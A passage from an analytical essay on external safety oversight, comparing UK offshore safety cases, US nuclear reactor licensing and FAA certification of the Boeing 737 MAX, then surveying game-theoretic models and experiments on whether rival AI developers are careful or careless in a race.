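HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the first round of safety cases in unusual detail. Operators submitted 216 for existing installations, all on time. By March 1995, HSE had raised 13 objections that a company had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent it.

Some of these led to changes. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating production platform. Another agreed to shield the route to its lifeboats from heat. A third could not show that the risks on its drilling rig were tolerable, so it withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. Each major change cost between about £10,000 and £8 million.

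When HSE looked at a limited number of cases, it found that about 10% of its written queries and objections had led to tangible improvements in safety. Another 45% had led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% had produced extra information. HSE suggests that its assessments may have had at least as much effect indirectly, because companies that expected scrutiny fixed problems before submitting their cases. That seems likely, but nobody can count the problems companies fixed for that reason.

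### Most of the money went on steel

HSE hired Aberdeen University researchers to estimate what the regulations had cost by the end of 1995. Later figures come from *Cost Benefit Analysis*, part of HSE's 2019 review of the current regulations, which replaced the earlier ones in 2015.

| Cost | Whole industry | Per installation |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with the original regulations, 1992–1995 | £1.19–1.36 billion | About £5.5–6.3 million |
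| Moving to the 2015 regulations (one-off) | About £43 million | About £140,000 for a production platform, £120,000 for others |
| The regulator's charges for assessing that move | About £2.6 million | About £8,100 |
| Forecast yearly cost of the 2015 changes to HSE's rules | £14 million a year | About £36,000 a year |

The first row is in 1995 prices, and its figure per installation is the total divided by the 216 existing installations. The last row is in 2009 prices and comes from the government's original forecast, which Burger (2019) cites in *Evidence Review*. The forecast spreads one-off costs over several years, so its figure can't simply be added to the rows above. *Cost Benefit Analysis* doesn't measure the running costs, because companies had only just finished the move and their spending hadn't settled.

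Paperwork was a small part of the early cost, though managers complained about it a lot. The 19 companies that supplied figures spent £971 million between 1992 and 1995. About 80% of this went on physical changes, including £202 million for refuges where workers could shelter from fire and smoke, and £121 million for moving or separating living quarters. Preparing the safety cases took about 14%. The true share was probably somewhat higher, since many companies left out their managers' time.

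The regulator charges by the hour. Its bill for assessing the changes in 2015 averaged £8,100 per installation but reached tens of thousands of pounds for the most expensive. HSE's offshore rate rose from £322 to £332 an hour in April 2026, according to Thomas Carroll's *HSE Increases Cost Recovery Rates*. At the new rate, £8,100 would buy about 24 hours of an assessor's time.

### Did the North Sea become safer?

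HSE's most striking evidence comes from 13 installations whose safety cases estimated risk before and after the planned improvements. Across all 13, the expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%.

These are predictions by the operators' own staff and contractors, not accident counts. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and they were undergoing major modifications anyway, partly for commercial reasons. But the estimated risk to a person on board fell by 60% even on the newest platform in the sample, which started production in 1993 and was probably designed while the regulations were taking shape.

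It is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to safety cases. The same 19 companies spent £465 million between 1988 and 1992 on emergency shutdown valves, which isolate a platform from its pipelines. The burst gas pipeline on Piper Alpha had shown why these valves mattered, and the government made them compulsory in 1989 through an ordinary, specific rule, four years before the safety case regulations took effect. When the Aberdeen researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies, 9 acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 named Cullen's report as the main influence. Since that report had proposed safety cases, some of those companies may have been preparing for the regulations before they existed.

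Serious oil and gas releases became less common over the next two decades, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from the records how much safety cases contributed. Releases are far more common than disasters, which should make them a better test, but HSE started its detailed database of them only in October 1992, so there is almost no comparable record from before the regulations. North Sea output also fell steeply after 1999, which left less oil and gas to leak.

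People who work under the regime mostly like it. In the 1995 survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. More than a fifth also wrongly thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, which may explain some of that confidence. In 2019, Burger asked whether a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. Twenty of 21 respondents from industry agreed, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. The dissenter from industry wrote that a company's whole management system controls the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". Burger's samples were small, and the respondents had invested years in the system and mostly had little experience of an alternative.

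### The Nimrod and the case for suspicion

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

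Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have been the best chance of preventing the accident. Instead, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork to document this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the result without checking it properly.

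In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe, as a safety case requires, tend to notice the evidence that supports them and overlook the rest. She thinks engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also points out that there is little good evidence that safety cases work, and the North Sea record adds little.

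Defenders of safety cases point out that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but to make them shorter and easier to understand, and to call them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who develop methods for writing such arguments, would require authors to search for "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to answer them. Others note that a regulator can be suspicious where the operator is not. HSE did this when it told one company that its risk calculations had fundamental flaws, and the company had to redo much of the work.

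The last reply is the most convincing, but it depends on a competent regulator. Leveson's criticism is about the people who write the case. Telling them to be more sceptical may not help much when their employer wants to start production, so someone outside the company has to be able to find the weak point.

In 1995, managers were already complaining about the volume of safety case documents. Burger reports that 24 years later there was a general feeling that safety cases were still growing and becoming less usable. A bad assumption can be hard to spot in an enormous document, and the workers it is supposed to protect are unlikely to read it.

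### What an assessor can find that a visitor may miss

A safety case can expose hazards that nobody would notice on a visit. None of the visiting teams warned Fukushima Daiichi's operator about flooding, but a proper safety case would have had to state the height of the largest tsunami the plant could survive and explain why a larger one was unlikely enough to accept. An assessor could then have asked why the operator had ignored the government's own earthquake researchers. HSE found in a similar way that the owner of a North Sea drilling rig couldn't show how it would pump water out of the lower hull after a flood, and the owner had to install more valve controls and a backup battery.

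Visitors are more likely than reviewers of a safety case to notice when a platform's practice is worse than its paperwork. Piper Alpha had a permit-to-work system, and a safety case could have described it accurately without revealing how badly the crew used it. An experienced operator from another company would have had a good chance of noticing this by watching a few shift handovers.

The assessor's advantage disappears if they can't judge the numbers. Suppose a consultant in the gas leak example had put the chance of ignition at 1% instead of 5%. The benefit of the new detectors and valves would fall to £16,000, and the most the operator would have to spend on them would fall to £96,000. The operator could then leave out the £300,000 system and still claim that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. The arithmetic would be correct, but only someone who knew how gas behaves around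 a compressor could say whether 1% was reasonable.

In the early 1990s, most operators hired contractors to do these risk calculations because they lacked the expertise. A regulator without that expertise would have to trust the contractor, much as Japan's regulator accepted TEPCO's claim that a long power failure was very unlikely. HSE had specialists who could challenge the calculations, and about 40% of the queries and objections it analysed concerned hazards and risk calculations. Even so, it wasn't satisfied with the models available for some dangers, such as a ship hitting a platform.

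Companies also had to submit a safety case for each new installation while they were designing it. HSE found that some of these arrived too late for its comments to have much effect, partly because companies waited until they could include more detail. By then, moving the living quarters away from the gas equipment would have meant redesigning the platform.

Problems also develop after a safety case is accepted. HSE (2025) lists recurring failings, including operators not telling independent verifiers about critical defects. The verifiers often confirm only that the operator has carried out its checks, not that the safety-critical equipment is in good condition. HSE also finds installations that don't comply with their own safety cases, particularly near the end of their working lives.

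## Licensing of reactors and airliners in the United States

Like an offshore installation in Britain, a commercial reactor in the United States can't run until a regulator has accepted it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes many of the detailed safety requirements itself, and the applicant has to show that its plant meets them.

### One reactor licence, step by step

A company usually applies for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, but it can instead seek a combined licence covering both. In March 2026 the NRC finished another set of rules, meant to suit any type of reactor, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history published by a non-profit that promotes new energy technology.

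The application describes the site and the design, and includes a safety analysis. The company's engineers calculate whether the fuel would stay cool and the building would contain the radiation if, for example, a large pipe broke or the plant lost outside power. An applicant can submit a preliminary analysis for the construction permit, and then completes it for the operating licence.

NRC engineers check the analysis, send the company questions and record their conclusions in a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, also reviews the application. The NRC must then hold a hearing before it grants a construction permit, even if nobody objects, though since 2024 it has done this in writing. People who live near the site can ask for a contested hearing to challenge particular parts of the application.

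The operating licence comes with conditions. If a backup pump breaks, for example, the crew may have a fixed number of hours or days to repair it before they must shut the reactor down. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began stationing two resident inspectors at every plant. They can enter the control room on any day, while a team from the operators' own inspectorate, INPO, visits about every two years. If a plant is unsafe, the NRC can order the owner to shut it down, as it did at Peach Bottom.

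### What a licence costs

The NRC has to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets these charges:

| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| Standard rate for reviews and inspections | $337 an hour |
| Reduced rate for advanced-reactor applicants | $154 an hour |
| Annual fee for an operating reactor | $5.554 million |
| Annual fee including spent fuel storage | $5.879 million |

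A hypothetical review that took 50,000 hours of staff time would cost $16.9 million at the standard rate and $7.7 million at the reduced one. The annual fee of $5.879 million is between four and five times what INPO costs per reactor. For a large reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the fee comes to only about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Preparing an application can cost far more than the NRC charges to review it. NuScale, which develops small reactors, has said it spent over $500 million and more than two million hours of labour on the application for its first design, which the NRC approved in 2020. Some of that went to engineering that NuScale would have needed even without licensing.

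### Nobody can resign from the NRC

Licensing is mandatory for every commercial operator. A chemical company could leave Responsible Care and keep making chemicals, but a reactor owner that dislikes the NRC must accept its oversight or stop running the reactor.

The NRC can also stop a deployment before it begins. In January 2022, it rejected an application from the start-up Oklo because the company hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents and the equipment the reactor's safety depended on. The NRC didn't have to prove that the reactor was dangerous. A peer inspector could have complained to Oklo's board, but Oklo could have built the reactor anyway.

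The number of accidents this power has prevented is hard to estimate, because nobody knows which of the corrected or abandoned designs would have failed. The power also helps only if the NRC uses it in time, which it didn't at Davis-Besse.

### The plants that nobody built

The most serious complaint about licensing is that it prevents useful plants from being built. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, according to Longstreth and colleagues, as applications multiplied and the regulator's staff didn't keep up. A 1971 court decision on environmental reviews then added about two years to pending cases.

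Two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania illustrate how the time from construction permit to operating licence later grew. Unit 1 took six years, from 1970 to 1976, and Unit 2 took more than thirteen, from 1974 to 1987. These periods include construction as well as regulatory review, so they don't measure how slow the NRC was. But the Three Mile Island accident happened while Unit 2 was unfinished, and new requirements are much more expensive to meet in a partly built plant.

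President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by trying to protect Americans from remote risks while ignoring the risks of other energy sources. The argument has some force. Suppose a delayed reactor would have generated 8 terawatt-hours a year, that a coal plant generates them instead, and that its pollution causes 10 early deaths per terawatt-hour. (These figures are illustrative.)

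8 terawatt-hours × 10 deaths = 80 deaths for each year of delay

To justify a one-year delay on safety grounds, the extra review would have to prevent at least 80 expected deaths. For an accident that kills 8,000 people, this would mean lowering its chance by one percentage point over the life of the plant, a large reduction for a reactor that was already fairly safe. If the replacement were a cleaner plant causing one death per terawatt-hour, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

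In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association for the nuclear industry, proposes that the NRC take no more than 18 months to review a new design, 12 months for a design it has seen before, and six months for a design that the Department of Energy or the military has already approved or tested. The institute says that none of its recommendations would lower safety standards, and that the NRC would make plants safer by spending less time on trivial matters.

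Defenders of licensing reply that critics blame it for the absence of plants that would not have been built anyway. Longstreth and colleagues favour faster licensing, but point out that orders for new reactors had dried up before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly, and labour and borrowing had become more expensive. In the 2000s, the NRC increased its staff by about a third to prepare for a wave of new plants, and by 2010 utilities had submitted 18 applications for 28 reactors. The NRC was ready to review them, but most were never built because a recession cut demand and cheap shale gas made new reactors look like a bad investment.

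The combined licence was meant to stop the NRC from demanding changes to a finished plant, but it also caused delay at the first reactors to have one, Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia. The builders kept finding small problems with the new design, and 180 changes had to go through the NRC's amendment process.

Licensing probably explains more of the reactor cancellations and delays in the 1970s and 1980s, when rules changed during construction, than of the disappointment after 2008. Review times are also a poor measure of the full cost of licensing, because a rule that requires a thicker wall costs money even if the NRC approves the drawings quickly.

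### Faster reviews since 2025

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already told the NRC to work faster and lowered the hourly rate for advanced reactors. Executive Order 14300 went much further, directing the NRC to revise all its regulations. By July 2026 the agency had more than 25 new rules under way, including a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

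The reviews themselves have become quicker:

| Project | Length of NRC review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Kemmerer, Wyoming | 18 months | Technical review finished nine months early and 11% under budget |
| Tennessee Valley Authority, Clinch River | 14 months | Construction permit in September 2026 |
| Dow and X-energy, Long Mott, Texas | 18 months | Construction permit in November 2026 |

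The figure for Clinch River comes from the NRC (2026) and the one for Long Mott from Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026). Longstreth and colleagues also report early results showing that NRC staff spend about 45% less effort than before on requests to raise the output of existing reactors, and finish about 90% of them ahead of schedule.

All three new plants still need an operating licence. According to BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor*, the Tennessee Valley Authority expects its reactor to start commercial operation in December 2033, more than seven years after the permit. Cutting several months from the review is useful, but most of the wait has other causes. None of these reactors has run yet, so they provide no evidence of how quick reviews affect safety.

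The NRC has also set deadlines for contested hearings, in which people challenge an application. These hearings often used to take years. Under a rule that applies from December 2026, most must finish within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on how complicated the case is. The NRC's general counsel said that a hearing will never be the slowest part of licensing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Hearings will begin soon after the NRC accepts an objection, instead of waiting for its staff to finish their review, so a local group may have to argue its case before it can read the staff's final safety evaluation. The rule also removes the file of documents that NRC staff used to compile for the parties, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

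In November 2026 the House voted to end the hearings that the NRC must hold even when no affected party asks for one (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Few people would miss these hearings, but the plan to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is harder to judge. From February 2027, unless there are significant objections, the committee would concentrate on safety questions that are "novel or noteworthy". It would also lose its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days. The NRC expects to save about $0.4 million a year, according to figures in *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). That is a tiny part of its $971.5 million budget, so the case for the change depends on whether it saves time.

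The NRC is also losing experienced staff. For 2026, it budgeted for about 121 fewer people working directly on reviews, inspections and similar tasks than the year before. Their available hours fell by 9%, but the costs that the standard hourly rate must cover fell by only 3%, so the rate rose by 6%. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most senior people and replacing them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

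New fee caps add to the pressure. Once a review reaches the cap, the NRC can't charge the applicant for more work, so managers have a reason to stop asking questions. Longstreth and colleagues warn that agencies with tight deadlines and too few staff often find ways around the deadlines, such as delaying the official start of a review. Such a delay would make the statistics look better without getting anyone a permit sooner.

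### Reactors without an NRC licence

Some companies have started test reactors without going to the NRC, because the Department of Energy can authorise them instead. The department reviews a preliminary and then a final safety analysis and checks that the reactor is ready to start, so this is also a form of licensing. Seven new microreactor designs had achieved a chain reaction by late November 2026, five of them as part of the department's pilot programmes (Freedom Bunker, *Seven Down, Three To Go*, 2026). The five included a test reactor from Oklo and reactors from Antares and Valar Atomics, two companies that had not replied when a reporter asked in April whether they would join INPO.

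These are mostly brief physics tests, with much less at stake than running a power station. But the Department of Energy wants the programme to succeed, and the United States has had trouble before with an agency overseeing reactors it wants to succeed. Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1956, it granted a permit for Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, although its own advisory committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The commission's chairman had agreed to attend the ground-breaking before the safety review was complete. Part of the reactor's fuel later melted, though no radiation escaped. Congress eventually split the commission and created the NRC to handle safety.

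A company that wants to sell power commercially must still satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under a rule from October 2026, it can reuse test data and analysis from the Department of Energy or the military. The NRC insists that it will continue to make independent judgements. The Union of Concerned Scientists and others opposed the rule, and some commenters feared that secrecy restrictions could keep civilians from checking the military data.

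Longstreth and colleagues give a good reason to worry about start-ups in particular. A company that will go bankrupt unless it demonstrates a reactor soon may accept risks that an established utility wouldn't. Because its owners will lose everything if they wait, they have little more to lose if something goes wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new airliner model also needs certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before an American airline can carry passengers in it. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

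The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing chose, paid and managed these employees, but they acted on the FAA's behalf when they approved a component or an analysis. They understood the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA could. They also had good reason not to delay a plane that Boeing badly needed, because airlines were ordering a rival Airbus model in large numbers.

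The 737 MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. It originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the plane, although the plane had two. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

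The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but its officials didn't fully understand the new version. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that separate groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the changes meant. The officials who decided what pilots needed to learn agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual after Boeing told them that the system operated only far outside normal flight. Boeing had a financial interest in their decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived these officials. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

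Investigators for the House transportation committee found in 2020 that people inside Boeing had seen warning signs years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis nevertheless assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

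Before the first crash, the approval process failed at two of the five steps of detection. The FAA had the right to examine everything, but it didn't look closely at the final version of MCAS, and the employees it relied on to check the plane on its behalf did not report what they knew. After the crash, the FAA recognised the danger. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash was therefore a failure to respond in time, since the FAA could have grounded every American 737 MAX immediately.

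### Did anyone outside Boeing notice?

No public evidence suggests that Airbus or any other manufacturer had spotted the fault before the first crash. Manufacturers don't inspect one another's designs, and Boeing would have been very unlikely to show Airbus its flight-control software. Airbus also had less to fear from a crash than one nuclear operator has from another's accident, since an airline that lost confidence in the 737 MAX could buy an Airbus instead. For the same reason, people might have dismissed a warning from Airbus as a sales pitch.

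Airlines had a little more information. In 2017 Lion Air asked Boeing about simulator training for its pilots, but Boeing staff talked it out of this. There is no indication that the airline knew about MCAS, but the training would at least have given its pilots some practice with the new model. The day before the first crash, the same plane had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew regain control, and they switched off the motor that was moving the tail. The crew's report left out important details, including their use of that switch. The airline's mechanics didn't find the real fault, and the plane crashed after taking off the next morning.

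Boeing hadn't told American pilots' unions that MCAS existed, so they couldn't warn anyone about it before the first crash. They complained loudly once they found out. On 27 November 2018, leaders of the American Airlines pilots' union met Boeing executives and pressed for faster action. The executives said Boeing was working on a software change but didn't want to rush it.

Pilots could report problems confidentially to NASA, which runs a reporting system for the FAA and removes pilots' names from the reports. After the first crash, a 737 MAX captain used the system to call the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Other pilots reported that the plane's nose had dropped unexpectedly soon after take-off, though these incidents may not have involved MCAS. The system works well for problems that pilots notice in the air, but it was much less useful for a hidden flaw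 that appeared only when a particular sensor failed.

Boeing's own engineers were best placed to raise the alarm, and they could go directly to the FAA. In December 2020, Congress tried to make them more willing to do so by passing a law that gave the FAA a say in which employees act on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those employees' work. The law also required manufacturers to give the FAA full information about systems like MCAS. The FAA still delegates work to manufacturers' employees because it can't replace the thousands of people who know how a Boeing airliner works.

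## Models and experiments of rivals who watch one another

Airbus had little to lose from a fault in a Boeing aircraft, but villagers who guarantee one another's loans must pay a penalty if a neighbour goes bankrupt, so they have a reason to watch him. They can also see more easily than a bank in a distant town whether he is using his loan prudently. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, credits this arrangement with most of the financial success of the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which makes small loans to groups of poor borrowers. The drawback is that it moves risk from the bank to neighbours who are less able to bear it.

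The argument depends on several assumptions that are more realistic for a village than for competing developers:

| Assumption | In a village | Among competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can see what the other is doing | Neighbours walk past the farmer's fields | Firms hide their methods and test results from competitors |
| The monitor pays if the other fails | The loan contract sets the penalty | The loss is uncertain and comes mostly through regulation or public reaction |
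| The monitor gains nothing from the other's trouble | Usually true | A competitor may win customers |
| The monitor can punish carelessness | Neighbours can refuse help or stop speaking to the farmer | Antitrust law limits what competitors may do together |

The second assumption holds best for American reactor owners, who must help pay for one another's worst accidents. The fourth matters more than it may seem, because watching a neighbour waste a loan doesn't help much if nobody can make him stop. *Group lending under dynamic incentives as a borrower discipline device* (2000) cites a model by the economists Besley and Coate in which group lending can make borrowers more careful if they face a credible and sufficiently severe threat of social penalties.

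### When is a competitor worth inspecting?

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to inspect a competitor's new system. Let p be the chance that the deployment is unsafe, L the loss that would fall on the inspecting firm if an unsafe deployment went ahead, d the chance that an inspection would stop it, and c the cost of inspecting. Without an inspection, the firm's expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c. Inspecting is therefore worthwhile when:

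p × d × L > c

When p = 0.05, d = 0.4 and c = $10 million, an inspection saves a firm that would lose $2 billion an average of $40 million, well above the inspection's cost. If the firm would lose only $200 million, the average saving is $4 million, and the firm does better by not inspecting. The break-even loss is $500 million.

The share-price losses that Barnett and King measured in the chemical industry give a rough idea of L. For a competitor worth $100 billion, the 1.1% loss they found in the years after Bhopal would be $1.1 billion, enough to justify the inspection. The 0.3% loss they found before Bhopal would be $300 million, which isn't enough. A firm's willingness to inspect could therefore depend on how recently the industry had a disaster.

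The result is also sensitive to d, which covers all five steps of detection. If an inspection, like the illustrative monitor described earlier, had an 8.4% chance of stopping an unsafe deployment, even a $2 billion loss would justify spending only $8.4 million.

Free riding further weakens the incentive to inspect rivals. If an accident would cost each of five competitors $200 million, a $10 million inspection might reduce their combined expected losses by $20 million. But no single firm would pay for it, since each saves only $4 million. They could solve this by contributing $2 million each to a joint inspectorate, which is roughly what nuclear operators did when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

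### The profit in a false alarm

A firm may also gain from delaying a competitor, which gives it another reason to inspect. Suppose that a delay is worth $100 million to the inspecting firm, that its shared loss is still $200 million, and that its inspectors honestly but wrongly condemn 10% of safe systems. If every alarm causes a delay, the expected benefit of inspecting is:

0.05 × 0.4 × $300 million + 0.95 × 0.1 × $100 million = $6 million + $9.5 million = $15.5 million

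The inspection now pays for itself, but more than 60% of the benefit comes from delaying safe systems. Only about one alarm in six is correct, because most systems are safe and even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. The firm also has no financial reason to train its inspectors better.

A dishonest firm could raise the alarm without finding anything. If it had a 30% chance of being believed, the lie would be worth $30 million on average, so the expected penalty would have to exceed that to deter it. If regulators discount competitors' warnings for this reason, d falls, which weakens the incentive for honest inspection.

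### How much trust does cooperation need?

The inspection condition treats the competitor's carelessness as given. Askell and colleagues examine the earlier decision about whether to be careful at all, and derive their five conditions for cooperation from a simple table of payoffs. Here is a version with illustrative numbers, in millions of dollars, showing what one firm earns:

| | Competitor is careful | Competitor is careless |
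|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 100 | 20 |
| Firm is careless | 90 | 50 |

If the firm thinks its competitor will be careful with probability t, being careful pays when:

100t + 20(1 − t) > 90t + 50(1 − t)

This requires t, the firm's confidence in its competitor, to be above 75%. The five conditions are this trust and the four payoffs. If an accident would hurt both firms so badly that they earned only $30 million each when both were careless, the firm would need 50% confidence. But if being the only careless firm earned $110 million instead of $90 million, no amount of trust would be enough.

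Inspection could let a firm show competitors that it is careful, which would raise t, and a firm that expected to be caught would have less to gain from carelessness. Askell and colleagues point out that trust and distrust both tend to reinforce themselves. They also think cooperation is easier when firms deal with each other repeatedly, because each can respond to what the other did last time.

They admit that the table is too simple. Firms can be careful to different degrees, neglect safety unintentionally, and disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. Their analysis also assumes that being first is fairly valuable, although in some markets later entrants do better.

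### A race between careful and careless firms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to dominate a field with AI. Two firms develop a technology over many rounds. A careful firm pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The firms share a small benefit every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A firm that is careless throughout has a probability r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Being careless only half the time halves that risk.

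Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 such players, who tend to copy whoever is earning more. Some are always careful, some are always careless, and others start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move.

In their main example of a short race, the prize is 10,000, a careful firm needs 100 rounds to finish, and a careless one moves 1.5 times as fast. Ignoring the small benefits along the way, two careful firms tie and split 100 per round, getting 50 each. Two careless firms finish sooner and would get 75 each per round, but with a chance r of a setback, each expects 75(1 − r). This is less than 50 if r is above one third.

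But when a careless firm meets a careful one, it takes the whole prize, worth 150(1 − r) per round, and the careful firm gets almost nothing. Careful play tends to spread only if it earns more against an even mix of careful and careless opponents:

50 + 0 > 150(1 − r) + 75(1 − r)

This requires r to be above 78%. In general, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), and they divide races into three zones:

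| Risk of a setback, for s = 1.5 | What earns the racers more on average | What spreads | Effect of making firms be careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | Little or none |

"Harmful" here refers only to the average earnings of the firms in the race. Han and colleagues found that the thresholds for a short race stayed the same when a setback also hurt the other racers, but the public can lose far more than any of them. Suppose each careless firm's setback cost bystanders ten times what a careful firm earns. Carelessness would then be worse overall whenever 1.5(1 − r) − 10r is less than 1, or when r exceeds about 4%, so large public harms nearly eliminate the range where regulation does damage.

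Han and colleagues also included a chance that others find out about a careless firm, which then earns nothing for that round. This penalty hardly matters in a short race, because a round is worth at most 4 and the prize is worth 10,000, but it matters much more in a race of a million rounds, where the regular income outweighs the prize. Exposing a careless developer may therefore do little good if it can still win. A monitor has to threaten the prize itself, for instance by getting a regulator to block the deployment.

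Copying the opponent's last move, which often sustains cooperation in other repeated games, doesn't help in a short race either. By the time the careful firm responds, the careless one is ahead, and it stays ahead because both then move at the same speed. Adding firms enlarges the middle zone because a careless firm is then more likely to win.

### Sanctions, rewards and promises

A second paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), lets careful firms slow down a careless opponent by giving up some of their own speed. In practice, this could mean reporting the opponent to the authorities or refusing to work with it. The prize and race length are unchanged.

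Sanctions work surprisingly well even when they greatly slow the firm that imposes them. If each sanction slows both firms by 1.5 or more, neither can ever finish the race against the other, and careful play tends to spread throughout the middle zone. But when sanctions slow the punisher only a little and the target a lot, they also suppress carelessness in the low-risk zone, where it raises the racers' earnings. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

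Rewards avoid that problem. A firm can give up some of its own speed to help a careful opponent go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If it gives up 1.5 and the opponent gains 3, the risk needed for this strategy to beat carelessness falls from 78% to 44%. But a firm does even better by accepting such help and never giving any, so generous firms remain rare. Sanctions reduced carelessness in the middle zone at least as well as rewards did, except when rewards slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more. Han and colleagues suggest using rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when it is clearly dangerous.

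The model assumes that firms can see who has been careless and that they never punish a careful opponent. Han and colleagues mention that a real firm might sabotage a competitor just to get ahead, but they leave out such attacks, as well as the temptation to raise false alarms.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled firms that choose whether to promise to be careful. A promise takes effect only if both firms make it, and only firms that break one face punishment. In one version, the punishing firm loses 0.3 of its speed and the firm that broke its promise loses 1. In another, both lose 1.

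The outcomes were better than with unconditional sanctions. When the risk was low, most firms declined to promise and were openly careless. At intermediate risks, the most successful firms made promises and punished cheats. At high risks, firms were careful without promising anything. Some cheats survived when punishment hurt the punisher as much as the cheat. Results were similar when an outside institution punished cheats by cutting their speed by 1 or 0.5, although the weaker penalty worked less well at intermediate risks.

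The promises work partly because firms that make them are careless when competing against firms that refuse, so refusing brings no advantage in speed. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes when the promising firms stay careful even against firms that refuse. In both cases, each firm faces one opponent at a time. A real developer usually sells the same product in competition with everyone, so it can't easily adjust its level of care according to which rivals signed an agreement.

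### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play a similar game. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and their main analysis covers 338 of them.

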